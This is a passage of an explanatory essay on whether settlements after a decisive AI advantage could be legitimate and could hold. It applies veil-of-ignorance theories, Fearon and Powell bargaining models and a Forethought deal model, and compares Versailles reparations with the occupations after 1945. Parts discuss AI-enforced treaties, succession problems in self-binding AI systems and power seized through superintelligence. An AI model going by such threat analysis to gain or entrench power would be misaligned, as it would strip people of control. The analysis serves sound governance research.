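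Suppose half the affected people live in the leader's country and half in the rival's. The imposed treaty gives the leader's people a well-being of 100 each and the rival's people 30. Under shared control, growth is slower and everyone gets 50. The imposed treaty has the higher average, 65 against 50, so Harsanyi's choosers accept it. Rawls's choosers reject it because its worst-off people get 30 instead of 50. Rawls also put equal basic liberties ahead of material gains, so he would have found it hard to accept a foreign board with the final say, even if it made everyone rich.

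Both methods have awkward results. Maximin can rule out a large benefit to billions of people because it slightly harms the worst-off, while Harsanyi's rule can justify sacrificing a minority for a higher average. His rule also requires comparing one person's well-being with another's, which many economists doubt is possible. Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. This is a serious problem if the leader carries out the thought experiment itself and announces that everyone would have agreed.

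A deal made before it is clear who will gain the decisive advantage comes closer to combining real and hypothetical consent. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while each still thinks it might lose. Real governments sign the deal, and each has a selfish reason to care about the loser's share. Researchers can use bargaining models to make that reason precise.

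Forethought calls this only a partial veil, since the parties already know a great deal about themselves. It also does nothing for a country that has no chance of winning, because neither contender fears ending up in its place. The signatories may also not understand what they are giving up. When the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests that parties could agree in advance to void a deal if a chosen future AI model finds it was badly conceived, given what they could have known at the time. They would have to agree on which model to trust.

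### Voters and their governments

If a government signs a treaty that most of its citizens oppose, treaty law gives their opposition very little weight. Under Article 46 of the Convention, a state that broke its own rules for approving treaties can use that breach to escape the treaty only if the breach was obvious and the rule fundamental. According to the United Nations' *Draft articles of the International Law Commission*, the drafters were this strict because they thought governments could not reasonably be expected to monitor one another's internal procedures, and because most states that had raised constitutional objections wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons. Still, EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone* lists Article 46 among the possible problems for a peace treaty between Russia and Ukraine.

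Democratic authorisation requires that the people who will live under a settlement approve it, directly or through elected representatives, and have some way to change it later. A correct signature alone is not enough. The imposed treaty fails this test even if the rival is a democracy, because the rival's voters cannot safely reject the terms.

Ireland's experience suggests how hard such votes are to interpret. The commentary on Article 51 includes the Anglo-Irish Treaty of December 1921 among the treaties that coercion of the negotiators may have tainted. The Irish parliament approved it by 64 votes to 57, and candidates who supported it won a clear majority in an election the following June. But voters knew that rejecting it could restart the war with Britain. Some must have wanted the treaty itself and others only peace, and we can't tell from the results how many there were of each.

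The leader's own citizens could not solve the problem by voting for the treaty, since they have no authority to put foreigners under their government. A worldwide vote would include everyone, but a majority could use it to divide the gains among themselves. The leader's tools of persuasion could corrupt either vote.

### Authority that serves the people under it

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that authority can be legitimate without consent. Roughly, an authority is legitimate over someone if following its directives helps that person do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. Drivers have reason to avoid collisions, and traffic rules help them do it. On this view, the leader may have legitimate authority over dangerous training runs if it understands them much better than its rival does. That would not entitle it to decide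 what the rival's schools teach. Raz also excludes from authority any matter where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly.

Ordinary governments have only limited authority of this kind because their competence is limited. A superintelligent system might direct people better than they could direct themselves on almost every subject. Raz's exception for personal and collective choices would then be almost the only limit on its authority, and that exception is the least precise part of his account.

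Allen Buchanan pays more attention than Raz does to how rulers gain and use power. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he requires rulers to do a credible job of protecting basic human rights and to respect those rights while doing so. They also must not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government. He requires democratic institutions too, where they are possible. A leading actor that cured diseases and kept the peace after overthrowing elected governments might pass much of Raz's test but would fail Buchanan's. Both tests are hard to apply when the ruler controls the evidence about how well it serves people.

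| Settlement | Actual consent | Veil of ignorance | Democratic authorisation | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imposed treaty | Fails | Passes for Harsanyi on the numbers above, fails for Rawls | Fails | Perhaps passes on dangerous training, not on disputes |
| Early deal between two powers | Passes for those two | Partly passes, but leaves others out | Passes only where voters approve | Depends on the terms |
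| Treaty the loser's voters can safely reject | Passes if they accept | Depends on the terms | Passes for that country | Depends on the terms |
| Competent rule without agreement | Fails | May pass for Harsanyi | Fails | May pass for Raz, fails for Buchanan if the ruler is a usurper |

The third settlement has the strongest claim to legitimacy among the parties, but a leader would have to give up much of its advantage so that the weaker side could safely reject the settlement.

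### People who cannot sign

A treaty between the leader and its rival would affect every other country. Under Articles 34 to 36 of the Convention, a treaty creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state accepts it in writing. If the treaty gives the outside state a right, the law presumes that the state agrees. The leader and its rival could therefore set up a fund for Brazil without waiting for its consent, but they could not legally forbid Brazil to train a large model unless it accepted the ban in writing or the ban had become customary law. This protection is fairly weak, because the two powers could reorganise the world economy Brazil trades in without placing a legal duty on it.

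Future people can't consent, and they have the most to lose from lock-in, in which values or power structures become very hard to change for a long time. Rawls tried to include them by supposing the choosers don't know which generation they belong to. His approach becomes difficult to apply when the settlement also affects how many people will ever live. Choosers who assume they will exist regardless may prefer a small, very happy population to a huge one that is almost as happy, but they may prefer the huge one if they count everyone who might exist.

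Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that a settlement should protect. If they do, their agreement would be even harder to interpret than a defeated government's, because the developer that wants their consent also trained their preferences. If every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could create the most voters. Forethought discusses deals whose outcome depends on which theory of consciousness later reflection supports. Negotiators could similarly postpone the question by reserving resources for AI systems until there is better evidence.

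Many people would object that representing these groups is unworkable. Future people can't instruct a delegate or dismiss a bad one, so the delegate may promote personal opinions in their name. Adding parties also makes agreement harder. Forethought observes that any participant in a collective deal can hold out for better terms, and that coordination gets harder as more people are involved. If a rival project were weeks from superintelligence, a conference that included delegates for future people might not finish in time.

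The reply is that a group can be represented without having a seat that carries a veto. Courts appoint guardians for small children without asking the children to choose. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations but cannot block their decisions. Negotiators could also limit how much they settle now. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim. It also mentions the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years.

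These limits work well for future people because they leave options open without anyone having to guess what those people will want. They do less for people alive now in weak countries, who can explain what they want but lack the power to insist on it. Impracticality is a poor reason to leave them out, since the UN General Assembly already has seats for 193 states.

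## Models of bargaining before and after one side wins

A settlement that people ought to uphold can still collapse if the stronger side would gain by breaking it. Political scientists study this problem with simple mathematical models in which two states bargain over something valuable and either can fight instead of agreeing. The models leave out a lot, including voters, generals and most kinds of mistake, but they show fairly clearly when a promise stops being believable. Forethought has built a similar model to work out how much the two leading AI powers could gain from a deal made before either had won.

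### Why states fight when they could make a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect the fighting to produce. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each state ($50 minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

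States that dislike risk have even more room for a deal. They would accept somewhat less than $50 to avoid a coin toss for $100, so they could find a split they both preferred even if fighting cost nothing.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations of why rational governments fight anyway. One is that they have private information and good reasons to lie about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it. An AI project would have similar trouble proving how good its secret systems were. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody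 can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals could both expect to win.

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This can lead to preventive war, when a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has a chance of winning. The declining state may fear only the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an invasion. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army before 1914, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone. But once Russia was stronger, nobody could have held it to the promise. This problem can arise even when neither side is secretive or unusually greedy.

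### What a fast shift in power does to promises

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that peace breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting.

Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the remaining 80. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning now, so war has an expected value of 24 a year to it and 56 to the declining state. Next year the rising state's chance will jump to 80%, and war will be worth 64 a year to it. From then on it will refuse to take less than 64, which leaves the declining state at most 36. Even if the rising state gives up the entire 100 this year, a patient declining state does better by attacking now for an expected 56 a year.

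Both states would prefer a permanent split of 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one to war now, which would give the declining state only 56 and the rising state 24. But both know that the rising state would no longer accept 40 next year, when it could get 64 by fighting.

A smaller shift would not lead to war. If the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 50%, it could demand 40 a year, and the declining state would rather wait and keep 60 than fight for 56. The largest rise that avoids war in this example is 25 percentage points. In Powell's notation, sufficiently patient states fight if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys.

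If war destroys half of everything or more, no shift is large enough to satisfy this condition. That may not rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, because the formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one now. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could disarm its rival with little destruction and leave it nothing, so the rival might prefer even a ruinous war today.

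The rival would have to be fairly sure that this was coming, though. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that it is much easier for the United States to reassure other countries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them if those countries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it that way. In the example, suppose the rising state will either stay at a 30% chance of winning or gain a decisive advantage and take everything. If the rising state stays at 30%, the declining state can keep 76 a year, compared with 56 from attacking now. The declining state should attack only if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 26%.

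Fearon doubts that AI would neutralise nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even from a superintelligent opponent. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

If control of the first superintelligence is an all-or-nothing prize, the two sides can't divide it, but Powell argues that they could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war. In Fearon's $100 dispute, a coin toss is worth $50 to each side and war only $30. But whoever lost the toss could refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it, which is another commitment problem.

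### A deal made before anyone has won

If promises lose their value once power has shifted, deals should be made before it shifts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. This is the self-interested version of the argument about a partial veil of ignorance.

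Forethought modeled the idea in March 2026. The model assumes that exactly one of the two countries will gain a decisive advantage if they make no deal, and that both agree on the odds. Each has 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase equally, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4, and 1 unit has a utility of 0.

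At even odds, the race gives each country an average utility of 2, which is also the utility of 100 units. Each would therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 instead of the gamble. Together they need only 200 units to match the gamble, and a deal would give them 10,000 to divide, so the surplus is 9,800.

The same method works for other odds. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its average utility is 4*p*, and it would accept 10 to the power of 4*p* units. China would accept 10 to the power of 4(1 − *p*) units.

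| US chance of winning | Units the US would accept | Units China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, with a utility of about 3.7. The United States prefers that to racing if 4*p* is below 3.7, meaning its chance of winning is below about 92%. The same is true for China, so both sides prefer an even split to racing when the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. A deal is still possible at 99%, but China might get little more than one unit.

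The model also gives both sides a reason to hurry. Suppose the American chance is 80% today, and news next year will move it to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 now. It would fall to 879 if the news favoured the United States and rise to about 9,688 if it favoured China, an average of about 5,280. Waiting reduces the surplus by more than 3,000 units on average, even though the odds might move closer to equal.

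In Forethought's general proof, rational parties have already taken into account whatever they expect to learn, so the average of tomorrow's possible odds must equal today's. The surplus curve bends downwards, so the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance towards even. The expected surplus therefore shrinks with delay, whatever the starting odds.

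The leading country may still want to hold out if the two would otherwise divide the surplus equally. The other country could offer it a larger share to sign now, and both would gain. The size of that share would depend on how far behind the other country was. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months and expects this gap to strongly affect what each would sign.

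### How much depends on disliking risk

These gains disappear if the two countries are risk-neutral, meaning that they value each extra unit equally. At even odds, the race is then worth the average of 10,000 and 1, or 5,000.5 units, to each country. Together they would need 10,001 units to match what they expect from the race, but the deal has only 10,000. The surplus is minus one because the race leaves the loser one unit that the deal does not include. Changing the odds makes no difference, because it raises one country's expected payoff by as much as it lowers the other's.

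This happens because racing destroys nothing in Forethought's model, so all the gains from a deal come from avoiding risk, as in Fearon's case of a war that destroys nothing. If the race destroyed a fifth of the winner's prize, a deal would give even risk-neutral countries a surplus of about 2,000 units at even odds. Anyone who thinks a race would be dangerous or wasteful therefore has a reason to favor an early deal, even without assuming logarithmic utility.

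It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. A government with logarithmic utility would rather have slightly more than 1% of the future for certain than toss a coin for all of it. That preference is plausible for a government that mainly wants safe borders and prosperous citizens, since a small part of such enormous resources would be enough for both. A government that wanted its ideology to spread everywhere might value the last thousand units nearly as much as the first. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked gambling with the survival of their states, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

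The surplus also depends on how much the loser would keep. At even odds, if the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, each side would accept no less than 1,000, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 8,000.

Overconfidence could do more damage. If each country put its own chance of winning at 95%, much as Russia overrated its chances in 1904, each would want at least 6,310 units, and no division could satisfy both. But with logarithmic utility, a deal would become impossible only if both were more than about 92% confident. With risk-neutral parties and a free race, even slight overconfidence would be enough to prevent a deal.

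### People outside the deal

Forethought says that in such agreements all parties improve their prospects and "nobody else is hurt". Whether a deal between two great powers hurts anyone else depends on what would happen to everyone else without it.

If one of the two powers was certain to take everything, other countries would get nothing either way. They might even benefit from the deal, because it leaves two centres of power instead of one and gives people some choice between systems. But the race might end without a decisive winner. Suppose the chance of that is 30%, and other countries would then control 4,000 of the 10,000 units. Before the deal, they can expect 1,200 units on average. If the two powers divide all 10,000 between themselves, the other countries lose those 1,200 expected units without having taken part in the negotiations.

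They could also lose influence, because two powers that have settled with each other need allies, suppliers and votes less than rivals do. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is meant to stop dangerous AI development rather than share out its proceeds, but it would concentrate authority in a similar way. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and would seek assurance that nobody else was advancing AI either. Other powerful states might join later, though the draft describes having few parties as an advantage because it makes the agreement more flexible.

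At even odds, the two powers need only a little over 200 units between them to prefer a deal to a race, so in theory they could give nearly 9,800 to everyone else and both still be better off. Forethought mentions that they might spend part of the surplus on moral public goods, but the model doesn't require them to. The claim that nobody gets hurt is therefore reliable only if the treaty reserves a share for outsiders.

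### Why repetition stops working

So far both countries have kept their word. But a winner that had agreed to an even split could double its holdings, from 5,000 units to 10,000, by breaking the agreement.

Ordinary agreements between states hold partly because the parties will have to deal with each other again. Suppose two powers each get 50 a year under a deal. If one cheats, it gets 60 for one year, then 30 a year once the other retaliates. A government that cares about the future won't cheat, because it would gain 10 once and lose 20 in every later year. But if cheating gives it a decisive advantage, it gets 100 a year indefinitely and nobody can retaliate, so the more it cares about the future, the more attractive cheating becomes.

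Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. It doesn't matter how long they expect to share a town, because the victim of a successful shot can't retaliate.

Retaliation still has some effect when success is doubtful. In the example, suppose a failed attempt leaves the cheat with 30 a year. A risk-neutral power would cheat only if the chance of success was above about 29%, and a power with logarithmic utility only if it was above about 42%. The dislike of risk that makes an early deal attractive also helps protect it, until one side feels sure of winning.

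A penalty can replace retaliation only if it exceeds what the winner gains by cheating. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a country places assets with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. In Forethought's example, a country's current assets are worth 10 units and cheating would gain it 5,000, so even a deposit of everything it owns would be too small to deter it. The country might also take the deposit back by force.

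A country also cannot prove its good intentions by making a large, irreversible sacrifice in advance. An aggressive government would be just as willing to make the sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. And a sincere government may change once it has overwhelming power, or a different one may replace it.

### Four ways to make a deal hold

One of Forethought's proposals would prevent either side from getting far enough ahead to win. Both countries would grow in proportion, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind,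 in which an American AI system can do almost all remote work and China threatens war. The United States agrees to slow down under Chinese monitoring, and China might also get the previous generation of models or a payment.

The main weakness is that a hidden AI project is harder to find than a missile silo, and during an intelligence explosion it might need only a few months. Expense is also a problem, because the two countries would have to watch and deter each other indefinitely. Powell shows that a state may choose war if permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

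The parties could also agree to an interim arrangement that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next twenty years, then negotiate again near the end of that period. This limits the harm from a badly written deal, but it protects the weaker side only until the deadline. If the leading country's odds have risen from 50% to 99% by then, the amount the trailing country would accept in Forethought's model has fallen from 100 units to about 1. Both sides would foresee this and might race to be the stronger one when talks reopened, which could end the arrangement early.

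With self-binding AI systems, humans would no longer decide whether to cheat or retaliate. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation was a crude precedent. An AI version could respond proportionately to small violations, or damage its own country's assets if the government broke the deal. Patell and Guest point to a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

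But each side would need to know that the other's system worked as described and that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere. Patell and Guest also raise the problem of succession. A leader could use a restricted system for research that seemed harmless and then use the results to build an unrestricted one. Engineers might try to make the restriction carry over to every later generation, but that would make mistakes in the systems' goals very hard to correct. A rival could also fake evidence of an attack to trigger the penalty.

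The most ambitious solution would be for the United States and China to jointly build an AI-controlled military strong enough to stop either of them from breaking the deal. Foreign peacekeepers do a milder version of this after some civil wars, but nobody has done it for two great powers. Any force that strong would be tempting to capture. Forethought thinks this danger might matter less with AI, because the two countries could design the system together and check that nobody had tampered with it.

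Two countries that built an AI to enforce their agreement would still have to decide who could change its instructions, and whoever had that power could end up governing both countries. Building the enforcer would also take time, during which one side might pull ahead and lose interest. A gentler alternative is to merge some functions, including AI development itself, so that each country depends on the other. Members of the European Union did this gradually with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

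Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine several methods. Balanced growth looks the most promising because it aims to prevent a decisive advantage, whereas the other methods must keep restraining a country that has already outgrown its rival. It also depends most heavily on inspection, which both countries would have to set up while the race was still close.

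### Contracts for circumstances nobody can foresee

Even parties that want to keep an agreement may find that its terms no longer make sense. For example, a business might have a long lease on a neon sign when war brings restrictions on lighting at night. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe surveyed tools from contract and treaty law that might help agreements written before advanced AI arrives still work afterwards. AI makes the problem harder because negotiators may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. A treaty could promise the loser 20% of the winner's national income, and then most production might move to automated factories that no country counts in its income.

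O'Keefe's general solution is for the parties to bind themselves now to certain decisions that someone will make later, with better knowledge and within limits set in advance. The survey covers five tools:

- An option stops one party from withdrawing an offer, so the other can accept it later.
- Impossibility doctrines release parties from their duties when circumstances change drastically.
- Standards use loose wording, such as "a fair share", in place of a fixed rule.
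- Renegotiation releases the parties from some terms under certain conditions and expects them to agree on new ones.
- Third-party resolution gives an outsider the power to make binding decisions in a dispute.

All five leave some question open, and the stronger side may get to answer it. A leading actor could announce that circumstances had changed too much for the old terms to apply, decide that a fair share was 2%, or reopen talks with a rival that could no longer refuse. It might also own the AI systems that the arbitrator relied on.

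O'Keefe replies that these tools do not really change a contract, because they only decide what it requires in a new situation. This distinction is reasonable when an independent court decides, but it offers little protection when the leader does. O'Keefe accepts that a powerful party could exploit flexibility and that the danger will sometimes outweigh the benefit. A fixed obligation can also go badly wrong if it rests on an assumption that is unlikely to survive the transition.

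Fixing the size of the loser's share in advance seems wise, since the leader would have the strongest motive to reinterpret it. The form could stay open. A treaty might let whoever falls behind choose to take its share as income, computing power or access to AI systems. This flexibility favours the weaker side, provided the leader honours the treaty.

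## Versailles, the Marshall Plan and the occupations after 1945

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, is the best-known settlement that left open how much the loser would owe. Germany gave up about an eighth of its European territory, cut its army to 100,000 men and accepted Allied troops in the Rhineland, along its western border, for up to fifteen years. It also agreed to pay reparations, but the Allies could not agree on a total, so they gave a Reparation Commission until May 1921 to set one.

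The Treaty of Versailles collapsed within twenty years, but the arrangements that the Western Allies made for Germany and Japan after 1945 have lasted. The details of these settlements give much less clear support than their outcomes do to the common conclusion that harsh settlements fail and generous ones work.

### What Germany owed and what it paid

Germans called Article 231 of the treaty the "war guilt clause", but *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks, 1978) points out that it never mentions guilt. It made Germany and its allies responsible for the losses their aggression had caused, and the next article limited the claim to civilian damage. Austria and Hungary signed the same clause without treating it as a confession, but German politicians attacked it for years.

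In April 1921 the commission set reparations at 132 billion gold marks, or about $33 billion. The defeated powers officially owed this jointly, though only Germany could pay much. A week later, in London, the Allies divided the sum into three series of bonds. *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default* (Ritschl 2012) compares the running total with the size of the German economy before the war.

| Bonds | Billion gold marks | Running total as a share of 1913 GDP | Did Allied experts expect payment? |
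|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20% | Yes |
| B | 38 | 100% | Yes |
| C | 82 | Over 260% | No |

The C bonds existed mainly to mislead voters in the creditor countries. French and Belgian politicians could say that Germany still owed 132 billion, while their experts planned on 50 billion. According to *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*, Germany was to pay 2 billion a year plus 26% of the value of its exports, and the commission would issue the C bonds only when those payments could cover the interest. In April the German government had offered 50 billion in present value, so the two sides were much closer than they appeared.

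The larger number did damage even though Allied experts did not believe it. Ritschl describes something like a tax boycott in Germany when people learned in late 1920 that the bill might be far higher than they had expected. Tax receipts fell, and the government went back to printing money.

Germany paid its first billion in cash in the summer of 1921, while Allied troops held its western customs posts and the area around Düsseldorf. After the Allies gave up the customs posts, cash payments almost stopped for three years. Deliveries of coal and timber continued but fell short. In January 1923, after the thirty-fourth coal default in thirty-six months, French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. The German government printed money to fund passive resistance, and by November the mark was worthless.

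Marks calculates that the Ruhr occupation nevertheless made a profit of nearly 900 million gold marks. But it isolated France, whose own currency was falling. France needed American loans, and the bankers insisted on terms that made any future sanctions against Germany almost impossible. Three revisions followed:

- The Dawes Plan of 1924 started payments at 1 billion a year, rising to 2.5 billion, and gave Germany a large foreign loan.
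- The Young Plan of 1929 set lower payments for 59 years, with only 660 million a year unconditional. In return for Germany's acceptance, the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years early.
- The Lausanne agreement of 1932 followed a one-year moratorium and replaced the remaining debt with a final 3 billion. It never took effect, because the main recipients would not ratify it unless the United States forgave their own war debts.

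Germany paid about 20.6 billion gold marks in total, less than a sixth of the headline sum. About 7.6 billion of this came before the London schedule, mostly as credit for state property in the territories Germany had lost.

Germany also borrowed at least as much abroad under the Dawes Plan as it paid in reparations. Ritschl explains that this suited both the government and its lenders because the plan gave private creditors first claim on Germany's foreign currency. A New York bank could lend to a German city without worrying that reparations would prevent the city from paying interest. The German government had little reason to object, because every new loan left less foreign currency for reparations to France. A Foreign Office memorandum of 1924 observed that private creditors would become hostages in the next quarrel over reparations. Hitler's government defaulted on many of these loans,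 so foreign investors in effect paid part of Germany's reparations.

### Whether the terms were ruinous

Soon after resigning from the British delegation in protest, John Maynard Keynes argued in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that Germany could pay at most £2 billion (40 billion gold marks), far less than the Allies were discussing. He proposed settling for that amount. Germany would receive credit for a quarter of it in return for property it had handed over, and would pay the rest in thirty interest-free instalments. He warned that trying to extract much more would bring economic ruin and eventually a war of revenge.

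That limit is not far below the 50 billion the Allies later planned on, although interest made their version much more expensive. In *The Carthaginian Peace*, published posthumously in 1946, the French economist Étienne Mantoux replied that Germany could have met the treaty's demands if it had wanted to. According to The Spectator (1946), he argued that Hitler spent seven and a half times as much on armaments in six years as Keynes had thought Germany could pay.

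This shows that the resources existed, but not that Germany could have sent them abroad. Germany could buy tanks with marks, but to pay France it needed francs or dollars. It could earn those only by exporting more than it imported, and manufacturers in the Allied countries did not want more German competition. Hitler could also hold down wages and consumption in ways no elected government would have survived. Mantoux also blamed Keynes's influence for the outbreak of the Second World War, as *Mantoux and the Economic Consequences of Mr Keynes* (2023) recounts.

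Marks thinks historians have focused too much on Germany's capacity to pay reparations and too little on its determination not to. German tax rates were well below those in the victor countries. Government records show that in 1922 and 1923 ministers put off reforming taxes and stabilizing the currency, hoping to get reparations reduced. She also thinks economists have exaggerated the problem of converting marks into foreign currency.

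By Ritschl's figures, the Dawes payments were worth 68% of a year's GDP, and Germany actually paid less than 2.5% of GDP a year. To pay this without borrowing, Germany would also have had to close its budget deficits, at a combined cost of 4–5% of GDP. That would have meant raising taxes or cutting spending by about 15%, which is a lot for a new democracy but not impossible.

Ritschl argues that the real danger was Germany's borrowing. The Young Plan was going to remove most of the priority that private lenders had over reparations. After this leaked in March 1929, long-term lending fell sharply, ending the year down 75%. The government had to borrow from the central bank, which demanded severe cuts in return. Marks dates the decisive flight of capital to after the election of September 1930 and attributes it to Hitler's success. If she is right, the Nazis' electoral gains were partly a cause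 of the financial crisis as well as a result of it.

Keynes's critics have the better case on the economics, at least for the sum the Allies meant to collect. Keynes was closer to the truth about the politics, since a dictatorship and a war of revenge did follow, but by then the Allies had largely stopped enforcing the settlement. Marks argues that it was unwise to impose such insulting terms without being ready to enforce them. This was a commitment problem, because the loser grew stronger. Germany promised to pay while it was weak, and by the time the larger payments came due it was strong enough to refuse.

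### What drove the Nazi vote

The Nazi Party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, 18% in September 1930 and more than a third in July 1932. The size of the reparations bill does not explain the timing of this rise, because by the 1930 election Germany was paying less than half of what it would have owed under the Dawes Plan.

Hyperinflation doesn't explain it either. In a study of more than 500 cities, Galofré-Vilà found no connection between how much prices rose locally in 1923 and how people voted a decade later.

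The spending cuts and tax rises that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning imposed by emergency decree from 1930 to 1932 look more important. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections. An increase of one standard deviation in local austerity (roughly the typical gap between one place and the average) went with a rise of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote. The result held between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets.

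The banking crisis of 1931 increased support for the Nazis. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues) traces which towns depended on Danatbank, the big bank whose failure set off the panic. Exposure to the bank increased the Nazis' gains between 1930 and 1932 by up to 2.9 percentage points, and by about 6 points in towns with a long history of antisemitism. The failure of another large bank had similar effects on local incomes but did not produce the same surge in Nazi votes. Nazi propaganda had singled out Danatbank, whose head was Jewish. Economic distress seems to have helped the party most where it could exploit existing prejudice.

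King and Rosen (2008) found that some of the groups that the depression hurt turned to the Nazis and others turned away from them. The unemployed were more likely to vote Communist.

The war itself also affected later voting in Germany. *War and Nationalism* (De Juan, Haass and colleagues, 2023) used records of 7.5 million German soldiers who were wounded or killed. Whether a wounded soldier died depended largely on chance, so it should have had little to do with politics in his home county. Nationalist parties, including the Nazis, did 2.6 percentage points better in counties where an unusually large share of the casualties had died. Civilians, rather than returning soldiers, accounted for the difference.

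All these studies compare one part of Germany with another, so they can't measure the effect of something that happened to the whole country at once. If anger about Versailles had added ten points to the Nazi vote in every town, none of them would have detected it.

Reparations also affected some of the causes that the studies did find. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and end reparations, according to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues. Doerr and colleagues note that the quarrel with France over reparations limited how much the central bank could help when the banks failed. Each new round of bargaining reopened the argument about war guilt, even when it reduced the payments, according to the University of Oregon's *The Burden of Reparations*. In a referendum in December 1929, 5.8 million people voted against the Young Plan, far short of the majority needed, but the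 campaign brought Hitler national attention and wealthy backers. Reparations probably did more harm through the debts and quarrels they caused than through the money that left the country.

### Surrender and occupation in 1945

The settlement of 1945 began more harshly than the one of 1919. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and in June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took supreme authority in Germany. The country lost about a quarter of its prewar territory, some twelve million Germans fled or were expelled from their homes further east, and the occupiers put surviving Nazi leaders on trial. Until 1947 the American commander had orders to do no more to revive the German economy than the occupation needed.

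In 1948 the three Western military governors told the leaders of the West German states to convene an assembly and write a democratic, federal constitution. Delegates from the state parliaments drafted the Basic Law, the governors approved it in May 1949, and the state parliaments ratified it without a referendum. The Western powers kept control of foreign policy and several other matters until 1955.

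In Japan the Americans governed through the existing ministries and kept the emperor. The Japanese government drafted a constitution that General Douglas MacArthur thought too conservative, so in February 1946 his staff wrote another in about a week. The Japanese parliament debated it, made some changes and adopted it that autumn. The constitution renounces war, and Japan did not amend it in the next 75 years. The Americans also forced landlords to sell most of their rented land and let tenants buy it cheaply. The occupation ended in 1952, though American bases stayed.

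Neither constitution would have passed the test of actual consent, because neither country could safely refuse it. Public support in West Germany also came late. In American surveys between 1945 and 1949, around half of respondents said Nazism was a good idea badly carried out. In 1951, the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off, and only about 2% chose the present. By 1963, around six in ten did. Many presumably accepted the new order because they had come to live well under it.

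The Soviet Union, by contrast, dismantled factories and railway track in its zone, then took a share of the zone's output until the end of 1953. Estimates of the total start at about $10 billion, the amount Stalin had asked for at the Yalta conference. The zone had fewer than twenty million people, so even after adjusting for price changes, the Soviet Union took several times as much per resident as the Allies had received from Germany after 1919.

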